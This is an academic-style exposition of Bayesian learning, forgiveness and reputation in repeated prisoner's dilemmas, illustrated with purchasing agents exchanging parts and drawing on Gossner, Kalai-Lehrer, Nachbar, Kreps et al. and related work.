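The sequential test needs a specified rival type. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, used relative entropy to study reputations, and Mailath and Samuelson present a version of the argument that holds whatever other types the observer has in mind. Suppose the true type plays the same move, or the same random mixture of moves, in every round, and the observer gave it prior probability μ. In each round the observer forecasts the next move by averaging over all the types it still considers possible. Its error in that round, dₜ, is the relative entropy of its forecast measured against the true type's probabilities. Then

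E[d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …] ≤ −ln μ,

where the expectation is over the play that the true type actually produces, and the sum runs over the whole game, however long.

The observer's probability for any history is μ times its probability under the true type, plus the other types' contributions. It is therefore at least μ times the true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the observer's is at most −ln μ. By the chain rule for relative entropy, the expected value of this logarithm over a whole history equals the sum of the expected errors in each round. That sum therefore can't exceed −ln μ, however long the game lasts.

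Suppose the counterpart's true type is ALLC, which always cooperates, and the observer gives that type a prior probability of μ = 0.01. The observer's total error over the game is then at most −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61. In a round where it gives cooperation a probability of c, its error is −ln c. A forecast of 50% or less adds at least 0.69 to the total, so the observer can make at most six such forecasts in the whole game. It can make at most 43 forecasts of 90% or less. Even with a prior probability of one in a million for ALLC, it could make at most nineteen forecasts of 50% or less.

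The limit does not determine when the errors occur. The table shows three observers that each assign a prior of 1% to ALLC and the other 99% to a single rival type. In every case, the counterpart is actually ALLC.

| Rival type with 99% of the prior | Forecasts of cooperation | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD (always defect) | 1% in round 1, then 100% | 4.61, all in round 1 |
| RANDOM | 50.5% in round 1, rising past 90% by round 12 | 4.61, mostly in the first ten rounds |
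| Cooperates for 50 rounds, then always defects | 100% in rounds 1–50, 1% in round 51, then 100% | 4.61, all in round 51 |

The third observer predicts the first fifty moves perfectly while remaining 99% sure of the wrong type. The two types behave identically until round 51, so that round gives the observer its first evidence of which type it faces.

If a type chooses its moves at random, the limit holds on average, and an unlucky run can exceed it. Mailath and Samuelson use the result to calculate how much a patient player can gain by imitating a commitment type.

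### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and its premise

Gossner's bound applies when one side watches and the other follows a fixed rule. But two purchasing agents may both be learning, and each may change its behaviour as it learns. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players can still learn to predict each other. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, meaning their complete rules for the repeated game. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, and the players update them by Bayes' rule, their forecasts of future play become accurate in the long run.

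If the players also choose best replies to their beliefs, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its strategy alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the theorem for multi-agent learning. For any tolerance ε, there is a round T after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players' strategies and forecasts fit together to within ε. The theorem gives no formula for T, so a purchasing agent with only ten rounds may not benefit from this long-run guarantee.

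The simplest way to satisfy the premise is for each player to give the other's true strategy some positive prior probability, however small. Economists call this a grain of truth. It is also enough to meet the weaker condition that neither player gives probability zero to anything that has a positive probability of happening.

An agent can give every computer program a positive prior, because there are only countably many of them, for instance by halving the probability for each extra bit of length. The mixture argument behind Gossner's bound then works for any fixed program, but the guarantee is weak. A deterministic program 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) long gets a prior of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, so the agent could make up to 8,000 forecasts that give the program's actual move a probability of 50% or less. A shorter list of likely types gives a far better guarantee, provided the true type is on it.

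If the counterpart's true type is not among those the agent considers, the agent may never notice. Suppose it assumes every counterpart cooperates at some fixed rate, and it meets one that alternates between cooperation and defection every round. Its forecast of cooperation will settle at 50%, although anyone reading the record could see the pattern. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) describes the same failure in fictitious play, a standard learning model in which each player assumes the other ignores the history. The players can fall into cycles that neither detects, even though they are obvious to an outsider.

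An agent's forecasts can still become accurate when its prior gives zero probability to the exact truth. For example, a prior spread evenly over all cooperation rates from 0 to 1 gives zero probability to each exact rate, but the agent's forecasts become accurate if the counterpart has a fixed rate. After 90 cooperations in 100 rounds, this agent forecasts cooperation with probability 91/102, or about 89%.

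### Nachbar's objection

Nachbar shows that no forecasting rule can learn to predict every strategy. For any rule, there is a counterpart that defects whenever the rule makes cooperation more likely than not and cooperates otherwise, so the rule's predicted probability of cooperation is off by at least one half in every round. An agent can therefore learn only if it limits the strategies it considers, and Nachbar's main objection is that this limited set will often exclude what a rational counterpart would do.

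Matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other uses one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin flip every round. Each could learn to predict any of the three, and should use what it learns. One best reply is to show either side in the first round and, in every later round, the side that beats the other player's first move. That strategy isn't among the three, so if both players use it, each is certain that the other is using a simpler strategy than it is. From the second round on they repeat the same pair of moves, whereas in the game's only equilibrium both would keep flipping coins.

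Adding the new strategy to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to the longer list is more complicated still. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) proves that in a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three requirements at once: players can learn to predict any strategy in a given set, the set is varied enough not to assume an equilibrium in advance, and it contains a best reply for each player. The proof pairs each strategy with an "evil twin", a strategy for the other player. Anyone who learned to predict the twin would want to stop using the original strategy.

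The prisoner's dilemma largely avoids this form of inconsistency, as Nachbar notes, because defection is the better move in a single round no matter what the other player does. If both agents are impatient enough to defect in every round whatever they believe about each other, each plays a strategy so simple that the other can easily include it among the strategies it considers possible. They will predict each other perfectly but earn only 1 point a round, which is a poor result for a firm that wanted a trading partner.

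*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooperative example from Kalai and Lehrer, in which each agent considers a limited set of strategies its counterpart might use. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some chosen round, or forever, and defects permanently once either side has defected. GRIM is the one that never defects first. An agent that thinks its counterpart will probably defect in round 20 does best to defect in round 19, which is also a strategy in the set. Each agent can therefore have considered the strategy the other actually uses. But the set excludes tit-for-tat (TFT) and every other forgiving strategy, so the example gives little reassurance about real strangers.

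### Replies to Nachbar

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires players to learn too much. They only need to be able to predict the play that results when both choose good replies. An evil twin often hurts itself too. In many coordination games, for instance, a player that keeps preventing coordination earns little, so a rational player would never behave that way and nobody needs to predict it. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian learning is possible in many games that Nachbar's theorem rules out. Matching pennies is still a problem, as are games between impatient players. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) confirms that the remaining problem is serious by describing very simple games in which players uncertain about one another almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

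Wyeth and colleagues instead make the set of strategies much larger, so that it contains every computable strategy and the best replies to any reasonable beliefs about the set. The obstacle is that each player's best strategy depends on a forecast of the other's, which depends on a forecast of the first. To get around this, they use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even when the program uses the same device. If a program queries the oracle about which of two moves it is more likely to make and then makes the other, the oracle answers at random and both moves become equally likely. Bayesian players with beliefs over this set converge to approximate equilibrium in any known repeated game. A computer can approximate the oracle as closely as one likes, but it can never determine how close it has come. The result shows that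 consistent beliefs are possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a method that a purchasing agent could run.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies the theory to language model agents, which choose their moves partly at random and don't reliably pick the best reply. Kang assumes that the agent draws one strategy for its counterpart at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best reply to it. As a share of the range of possible payoffs, the expected loss is at most the probability that two draws would differ, which is about 2% when the odds between two types are 99 to 1 and 50% when they are even. As the agent's beliefs become more concentrated, the randomness matters less and play approaches equilibrium.

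Kang's proof still assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives some probability to its counterpart's actual strategy. The experiments met this assumption by design. The model chose its counterpart's strategy from a short menu of deterministic rules, so one wrong prediction was enough to eliminate a rule. The menus also left out rules that would have been hard to distinguish from the cooperative benchmark. This is reasonable for testing the theory, but it doesn't show how often an agent's list would include a real stranger's rule.

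An agent can also give up strict Bayesian updating. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about the other's strategy, tests it against recent moves, and replaces it when it fails. Albrecht and colleagues' agent similarly runs a statistical test during play to check whether its assumed types fit the observed moves. For a purchasing agent, this seems the most practical answer to Nachbar's result, because the agent can start with a short list of types and find out when the list is wrong.

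### Predicting play without learning the type

Even where Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, the players learn only how the game will go if they keep playing as they are. Two ALLC players that mistake each other for GRIM never discover the error, because each cooperation has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those types.

Kang argues that an agent can treat two types as the same, without identifying which one it faces, if every plan open to it would earn as much against one as against the other. By this standard, ALLC (always cooperate) and TFT (tit-for-tat) with 90% accuracy count as different types even while their moves look alike, because constant defection would earn far more against ALLC.

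In the prisoner's dilemma, forecasting only the counterpart's next move doesn't help an agent decide whether to cooperate. Defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the counterpart does, so an agent that picks the best reply to the predicted move will always defect. Kang proves that such an agent ends up at an equilibrium of the single round. To sustain cooperation, it has to forecast how the counterpart would respond over many rounds to each plan it is considering. Simulations of five repeated games matched this prediction. They used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, playing against copies of itself.

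## The cost of trusting an exploiter and the cost of punishing a cooperator

The purchasing agent's choice of what to send depends on both its estimate of the stranger's type and what it would lose by trusting an exploiter or punishing a cooperator. If it estimates a 30% chance that the stranger is cooperative, sending either sound parts or rejects might be sensible, depending on those losses. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a long enough horizon, one loss is much larger than the other.

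### The belief at which cooperation pays

Suppose the counterpart plays either TFT or ALLD, and the agent must choose one of the same two rules for the whole game. At δ = 0.9 it can expect these totals:

| Agent's rule | Counterpart is TFT | Counterpart is ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 |
| **ALLD** | 14 | 10 |

An agent that defects throughout against tit-for-tat (TFT) gets 14 points instead of the 30 it would get by cooperating, so it loses 16 points by mistaking a cooperator for an exploiter. An agent that plays TFT against a counterpart that always defects (ALLD) gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so it loses only the 1 point it would have got by defecting in the first round. If *p* is the probability that the counterpart is TFT rather than ALLD, cooperating first is better when 16*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/17 (about 6%). Even an agent that thinks only one stranger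 in ten is cooperative should therefore open with sound parts.

The general threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). At δ = 0.7, punishing a cooperator by mistake reduces the agent's payoff by only 2.67 points, because there is less future cooperation to lose, so the threshold rises to 3/11, or about 27%. At δ = 0.5, it reaches 100%.

A TFT agent loses this little by trusting an exploiter only because it stops cooperating after one bad batch. An agent that never retaliates scores nothing against ALLD, 10 points less than it would have scored by defecting. For it to do better than a defector, the chance that its counterpart plays TFT must exceed 38% at δ = 0.9 and 56% at δ = 0.7.

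People in laboratories respond to the same threshold. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, who each played several repeated games. For each set of payoffs, they calculated how likely a cooperative counterpart had to be for cooperation to earn more than defection. By their seventh game, 56% of participants opened with cooperation where this threshold was 50% or less, compared with 16% where it was higher. Below 50%, cooperation also rose as the threshold fell, but in some of these games most people still defected.

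### Why suspicion outlasts misplaced trust

An agent that trusts ALLD receives rejects in the first month and can stop cooperating in the second. A mistaken suspicion of TFT is harder to correct because TFT's retaliation seems to confirm it, as happened with the language model described earlier.

How badly this misleads the agent depends on whether it accounts for its own moves. If it does, each bad batch has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change its belief, because TFT and ALLD both answer defection with defection. If it instead multiplies the odds of "hostile" by nine for each bad batch, as it could when it was sending sound parts itself, five months of retaliation raise those odds by a factor of 59,049.

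The loss from a false alarm depends mostly on how long the agent keeps defecting. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9, an agent loses 0.7 points if it defects once, 6.0 if it defects for five rounds before cooperating again, and 16 if it never cooperates again.

People may become too distrustful in a similar way. In the *Why So Cynical?* experiment, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when paid for accurate estimates. Participants who learned how each stranger would have behaved even when they withheld trust became less cynical than those who learned this only after trusting. Someone who withholds trust in such a game only misses the chance to learn, whereas a suspicious agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also provokes defection that it may then treat as evidence.

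Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions a rival explanation, that people underestimate how trustworthy others are because misplaced trust is the worse mistake. That is plausible for a game played once. When many rounds remain, misplaced distrust is worse, at least for an agent that retaliates.

A serious objection to the 1/17 threshold is that the agent doesn't have to commit to one rule. TFT opens with cooperation whatever the agent does, so the agent could defect in the first round, look at what arrives, and cooperate from then on if the parts are sound. This plan earns 29.3 points against TFT and 10 against ALLD. It beats constant defection whatever probability the agent assigns to TFT, and it beats opening with cooperation unless that probability is above 59%.

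Waiting to see what the other agent sends before cooperating works only if the counterpart cooperates first and forgives a defection. If the counterpart is GRIM, which never forgives, the first defection loses the agent at least 16 points. If both agents wait, both open with rejects, each concludes that it has met a defector, and they earn 10 points each instead of 30. So the 1/17 figure is best read as the threshold for an agent that expects a first defection to do lasting damage.

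### Noise and the case for forgiveness

So far a bad batch has always been deliberate. Game theorists use "noise" for accidents that turn an intended move into its opposite, and noise is hard on TFT. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the long-run average for two TFT players who make occasional errors as

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

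When two players both use tit-for-tat, each move copies the other player's last move, which was itself a copy. Errors flip some of these copies, and after enough errors a move is as likely to be a defection as a cooperation. The two players' current moves come from separate chains of copies with separate errors, so all four outcomes of a round become equally common.

This happens even when errors are rare, but it then takes a long time. At δ = 0.9, a 1% error rate lowers the expected total for two TFT players only from 30 to 29.0, and a 10% rate lowers it to 25.0. The calculation also assumes that players sometimes cooperate by accident as well as defect by accident. If a warehouse sometimes ships rejects by accident but never ships sound parts by accident, nothing restarts cooperation, and the long-run average falls to 1.

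One remedy is to let some defections pass. A player using generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, but after a defection it still cooperates with some probability *q*. A higher *q* ends feuds sooner. If *q* is too high, though, a selfish counterpart can profit by cheating on purpose. Suppose it defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points in the round when it defects. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the counterpart then gets 0 instead of 3. Over a very long game, cheating doesn't pay if

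3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2,

so *q* can be at most 1/3. Defecting in every round would earn the counterpart 1 + 4*q* on average, which stays below 3 as long as *q* is under 1/2, so the first limit is the one that matters. This is the version that Boerlijst and colleagues describe, which forgives one defection in three.

With rare errors, two players using this rule again average close to 3 points. Each defection provokes a retaliation with probability 2/3, so an accidental defection leads to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 defections on average, including the accident. At a 1% error rate, the long-run average score is about 2.97.

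If the game may end soon, the agent has to forgive less often to deter cheating, because retaliation comes a round later and might never come. The highest forgiveness rate that still deters cheating is 1 − 2/(3δ), where δ is the probability of another round. This is about 26% at δ = 0.9 and 5% at δ = 0.7. At δ = 2/3 it is zero, and even plain tit-for-tat only just deters cheating.

Forgiveness also loses points to exploiters. Against ALLD at δ = 0.9, the generous player gets 6 points where TFT gets 9, so false trust loses 4 points instead of 1. Opening this way is justified only if the chance that the counterpart plays TFT is at least 1 in 5, up from 1 in 17. The table compares the generous strategy with other rules. The last column assumes the counterpart plays either TFT or ALLD, with no errors.

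| Agent's rule | Long-run average with its own kind, rare errors | Total against ALLD at δ = 0.9 | Chance of TFT needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 1 | 9 | 6% |
| TFT | 2.25 | 9 | 6% |
| Generous TFT (*q* = 1/3) | 3 | 6 | 20% |
| Contrite TFT | 3 | 9 | 6% |
| Pavlov | 3 | 4.7 | 25% |
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 38% |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks like the best choice here, provided both sides agree about who was at fault. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts one round of retaliation, and then both sides resume cooperation. ALLD, which always defects, can exploit it only in the first round. But if the purchasing agent's inspector wrongly marks a sound batch as rejects, the agent punishes a firm that believes it has done nothing wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues show that after such a disagreement, two contrite players take turns exploiting each other, for an average payoff of 2.5 per round.

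Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. It recovers from both misperceptions and accidental moves, but it cooperates with ALLD every other round. With a temptation payoff of 5, it also fails to deter a selfish counterpart. Defecting twice against it earns 5 and then 1, the same 6 points as cooperating twice, so if later points are discounted at all, defecting is worth more because the 5 comes first.

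The best remedy depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster against players that had adapted. Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, prove that unforgiving strategies lose ground to forgiving ones as players become very patient and errors very rare. But *Forgiver*, a strategy that does well in noisy games where players take turns, fails when exploiters dominate the population, according to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013).

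People forgive defections more readily when some may be accidental, even without being told to. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. In most treatments the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, participants cooperated 63–77% of the time in the round after their partner's first defection, versus 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Many used tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and the successful strategies generally overlooked a first defection.

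A rule that forgives a fixed number of defections is easy to exploit once the other side works it out. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a counterpart that alternates defection and cooperation never triggers retaliation, and averages 4 points a round to its victim's 1.5. If a rule forgives at random instead, the counterpart can't predict which defections will go unpunished. Some participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' study also reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would attribute the defections to error.

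### The simulations of Delton and colleagues

An agent may also be unsure whether there will be a second round. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) argues that this uncertainty explains why people are often generous to strangers they don't expect to meet again. Treating a one-off encounter as repeated wastes one act of cooperation, but the opposite mistake can forfeit a long series of profitable exchanges.

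To test the idea, they simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation they paired the agents at random and assigned each pair either a single round or a repeated game of uncertain length. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner a larger benefit. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, and those that chose to defect did so in every round. The agents didn't know which kind of game they were in. Each saw only a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, though the values for the two kinds overlapped. Agents that earned more points left more offspring, which inherited their parent's rule with occasional small mutations.

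In the first set of simulations, every agent used Bayes' rule to judge whether an encounter was more likely to be one-off or repeated. Each agent's probability of cooperating after judging an encounter to be one-off could evolve, starting near zero, the recommended value in standard theory. In one set of runs, half the encounters were one-off, the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, and 16% of the encounters that agents judged to be one-off were actually repeated. When repeated encounters averaged five rounds, agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the encounters they judged to be one-off. When they averaged ten rounds, agents cooperated in 96%. With clearer cues that reduced the error rate to 7%, and the same ten-round average, agents still cooperated in 47%.

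The same arithmetic as in the parts trade explains much of this. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and ten rounds on average, two cooperators can expect 20 points each, while a defector gets 3 from a TFT partner. Defecting in a repeated encounter therefore loses 17 points, while cooperating in a one-off encounter loses 1, so cooperating is the better choice if the chance of a repeated encounter is above 1/18, or 5.6%. A 16% chance is well above that threshold, but a 7% chance is only slightly above it, which may be why cooperation rose only about halfway in the 7% runs.

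In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, and natural selection changed how much evidence they needed to believe that an encounter would be repeated. Selection made their choices more profitable even though their beliefs became less accurate. With the same modest benefits, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-off encounters and to defect in only 1% of repeated ones.

Delton and colleagues ran each set of simulations with benefits from 1.5 to 10 times the cost, average lengths from 2 to 100 rounds, and between 10% and 90% of encounters one-off. Cooperation in one-off encounters failed to evolve mainly where repeated cooperation was barely worthwhile, for example when games averaged two rounds and the benefit was less than twice the cost. They repeated all the runs with agents that defected by accident 5% of the time and with GRIM in place of TFT, so one accident ended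 cooperation permanently. These changes substantially reduced cooperation only when 90% of encounters were one-off. *We'll Meet Again*, a study of real social contacts, gives the premise some support. It concludes that truly one-off encounters are rare, since even a single meeting in the past month predicts some chance of another.

The results depend more heavily on the choice of strategies. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that a first defection loses so much in these simulations because TFT is unforgiving. An agent that defects in the first round also has to keep defecting. The biologists McNally and Tanner objected that a hesitant agent could defect in the first round and start cooperating if the encounter continued. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues accept that this would weaken selection for generosity but say that it wouldn't reverse it.

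That reply looks too strong when the benefit of cooperation is modest. A second round proves that the encounter is repeated, so an agent that opened with defection can restore cooperation with a TFT partner by cooperating from then on. With a benefit of 3 and ten rounds on average, opening with defection loses the agent 1.7 points in a repeated encounter and saves it 1 point in a one-off. Opening with cooperation is then better only if the chance of a repeated encounter is above 37%. At the 16% chance in the main example, the benefit would have to be about seven times the cost. The simulations show that selection can favour a trusting bias when first defections cause lasting damage, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so among agents that can easily repair a bad start.

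### When one betrayal is ruinous

All the thresholds so far use S = 0, so a cheated player gets only 1 point less than it would from mutual defection. Real losses can be much larger. A manufacturer that builds rejected parts into its products might face a recall or lose its best customer. Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, criticize standard models of repeated cooperation for leaving out S. The usual condition for cooperation, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), doesn't contain S because it assumes that each player already expects the other to cooperate, an assumption that an agent facing a stranger can't make.

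Lowering S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, raises the loss from trusting an exploiter to 1 − S but doesn't change the loss from punishing a cooperator. At δ = 0.9, an agent that plays tit-for-tat should therefore start by cooperating if the probability that its counterpart also plays tit-for-tat is above (1 − S)/(17 − S).

| Payoff for being cheated (S) | Chance of TFT needed, δ = 0.9 | Chance of TFT needed, δ = 0.7 |
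|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 27% |
| −5 | 27% | 69% |
| −15 | 50% | 86% |
| −100 | 86% | 97% |

So the case for trusting strangers depends on S. When S = −15, either mistake loses the agent 16 points, so it should open with the move that suits the more likely type. Dal Bó and Fréchette's data include one treatment equivalent to this game with S = −15 and δ = 0.75, where the threshold is 80%. The twenty participants in that treatment cooperated very little, although mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium.

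Forgiveness loses an agent even more points when S = −15. With δ = 0.9, forgiving one defection in three raises the threshold from 50% to 80%, because the agent loses another 16 points each time it forgives ALLD. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, likewise predict that players can forgive more when cooperation is less risky.

A betrayal can also be ruinous because it ends the game for the victim. Suppose S is 0 but the cheated firm goes bankrupt and earns nothing afterwards. If it trusts ALLD, it loses all 10 points it could have made by defecting, and the threshold is 38%, the same as for an agent that never retaliates. If the firm would also lose its other business, the agent has to include that loss.

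The agent can often reduce the danger by making the first swap smaller. If S = −15 and the first shipment is a tenth of the normal size, the agent loses 1.6 points through false trust and 17.8 through a false alarm, so the threshold falls from 50% to about 8%. This works against ALLD, which cheats at the first opportunity however little it gains. A hostile counterpart that plans ahead could send sound parts in the small swap and wait to cheat in a full-sized one.

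## Hostile agents that behave well until it pays to stop

A firm that has sent sound parts for a year may be one that would never cheat, or it may be waiting for a better moment to do so. A selfish firm gains by acting like a cooperative one if it knows that the purchasing agent is watching and will reward good conduct. Its good record is then weak evidence of what it will do once the rewards stop.

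### How a small chance of tit-for-tat sustains cooperation

Suppose two firms have agreed that their agents will make a fixed number of swaps. If each agent is certain that the other is selfish, backward induction leads both to defect from the start. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) changed one assumption, so that one agent sees a small probability μ that its counterpart can only play tit-for-tat (TFT) and otherwise expects it to be selfish. The counterpart knows about this doubt. In every equilibrium, both then cooperate in all but a limited number of rounds, and the limit doesn't grow with the length of the game.

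To make the proof easier to follow, we subtract from every score the 1 point that each player gets for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation then counts as 2 a round, defecting alone as 4, and cooperating alone as −1. We don't discount later rounds.

1. If the counterpart ever makes a move that TFT would not make, both sides know that it is selfish. Backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, and neither side earns anything more.
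2. A selfish counterpart therefore answers a defection with a defection, just as TFT would. Cooperating would expose it and gain it nothing.
3. The agent always has the option of cooperating until the first betrayal and defecting from then on. With *n* rounds left, this earns 2*n* against TFT and loses at most 1 against a selfish player, so the agent can expect at least 2μ*n* − 1. If it has just defected, it must first accept a round of retaliation, and can expect at least 2μ(*n* − 1) − 2.
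4. A selfish counterpart has the option of playing TFT for the rest of the game. A TFT player never finishes more than 5 points behind the other side, so the counterpart can expect at least 2μ(*n* − 1) − 7.
5. Now suppose the agent has just cooperated. If the counterpart defects, it earns at most 4 and exposes itself. If it cooperates, it loses at most 1 in this round and can expect at least 2μ(*n* − 2) − 7 afterwards. It therefore cooperates whenever 2μ(*n* − 2) − 8 > 4, which means *n* > 2 + 6/μ.

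If the agent believes there is a 10% chance that its counterpart plays tit-for-tat, a selfish counterpart will return the agent's cooperation as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If the agent puts the chance at 1%, the threshold is 602 rounds. The agent could still defect earlier, but each defection loses it points, which limits how often it defects. If the players avoid equilibria that are worse for both, neither defects until about the threshold.

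These bounds are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the agent were certain that it faced TFT, the formula would allow for defection in the last eight rounds, but the agent would defect only in the last one. For a twelve-month contract, the bound helps only if μ is above 60%, but we can work out one case directly. If μ is at least two thirds, there is an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate for ten months, a selfish counterpart defects in month 11, and the agent defects in month 12. The counterpart chooses month 11 because that is its last chance to exploit the agent's cooperation. When μ is smaller, the endgame is longer and much more complicated.

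During those ten months the agent's estimate of μ doesn't change, because TFT and the selfish player make the same moves.

This strategy can work even if the agent isn't fooled. In one variant, the agent almost certainly knows that its counterpart is selfish, but the counterpart isn't sure that the agent knows. The counterpart plays tit-for-tat to try to deceive the agent, and the agent pretends to be deceived because it profits too. Doubt about whether the other side simply enjoys mutual cooperation is less effective. If only one side has this doubt, both defect throughout. If both have it, cooperation becomes possible, but so does permanent defection.

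In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in a laboratory and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

### A patient firm and its customers

A firm can also build a reputation with a series of customers who each buy only once. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with the product-choice game. The firm chooses high or low effort, and at the same time the customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The table lists the firm's payoff first.

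| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 point more than high effort, so in a single round it chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and each gets 1. If the firm could bind itself to high effort, customers would buy the customised product and the firm would get 2, which is called its commitment payoff.

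When everyone knows that the firm is an ordinary profit-maximiser, a patient firm may end up with any average payoff from 1 to 2. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) showed that a small doubt about the firm's type removes the low averages. Suppose customers give a 1% chance to a commitment type that makes high effort in every round. An ordinary firm can copy this type. A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks high effort is at most 50% likely. As with the observer who gave ALLC a 1% chance, customers can make at most six such forecasts while the firm keeps making high effort, so at most six of them can buy the standard product.

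The firm gets 0 from each of those six sales and 2 from each of the rest. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives a lower bound on its average payoff, here 2δ⁶. That is 1.88 at δ = 0.99 but only 1.06 at δ = 0.9, barely more than the firm would get with no reputation. The bound holds in every equilibrium, whatever other types of firm the customers consider possible.

A firm may do better still by copying a less reliable type. Customers buy the customised product as long as they expect high effort more than half the time. If they think there may be a type that puts in high effort in two thirds of rounds, a very patient firm can copy it and average a payoff of at least about 2.33. Convincing customers takes longer, because such a firm is harder to tell from one they shouldn't trust. An opportunist can also profit from a reputation for keeping its promises, under conditions given in *A Reputation for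 Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022).

The result holds only if customers can see what the firm does. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, the customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if she does. If nobody buys, customers learn nothing about the firm, and its payoff can stay at zero even though they think it might be the commitment type.

It also gives very little in the prisoner's dilemma. The best single move to commit to there is defection, since opponents can exploit a player known to cooperate unconditionally, but a reputation for defection guarantees only 1 point a round. It is better to imitate a type that responds to the other side's moves, as TFT does in the 1982 model.

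### How reputations wear away

In the product-choice game, an ordinary firm can keep its reputation forever if customers see its effort perfectly, because a single lapse would expose it. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if customers see only a noisy signal of effort, and the firm would gain from departing from the conduct it is known for, they almost surely learn eventually that it is ordinary.

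Suppose the signal is right two times in three and customers are 99% sure that the firm is the commitment type. Even if they are certain that an ordinary firm would cheat, one bad signal only halves the odds that this firm is committed, which lowers their confidence to 98%. A firm with this reputation can therefore cheat once and lose almost nothing. But it faces the same temptation next month, and as its lapses add up, it produces more bad signals than a committed firm would.

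This is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's result, which concerns the firm's average payoff from the start of the game. With this signal and no commitment type, the only equilibrium outcome is low effort in every round, which gives the firm an average payoff of 1. If customers think the commitment type is possible, a sufficiently patient firm can expect an average of at least 1.75. Yet there is also an equilibrium in which such a firm almost certainly settles into low effort in every round eventually. The good rounds come early in that equilibrium, so a customer who arrives late may see none of them.

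The purchasing agent can mistake deliberate cheating for the warehouse accidents that make forgiveness sensible. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of doubt about the firm's type, such as changes of ownership.

### When a reputation fails to form

Unlike a one-time customer, a purchasing agent in a long contract cares about what its counterpart will do later as well as today, and this can stop a reputation from forming. In *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, Thomas and Cripps (1997) found that when equally patient players want the same outcome, a player trying to build a reputation can still end up with close to the lowest payoff the other side could force on it.

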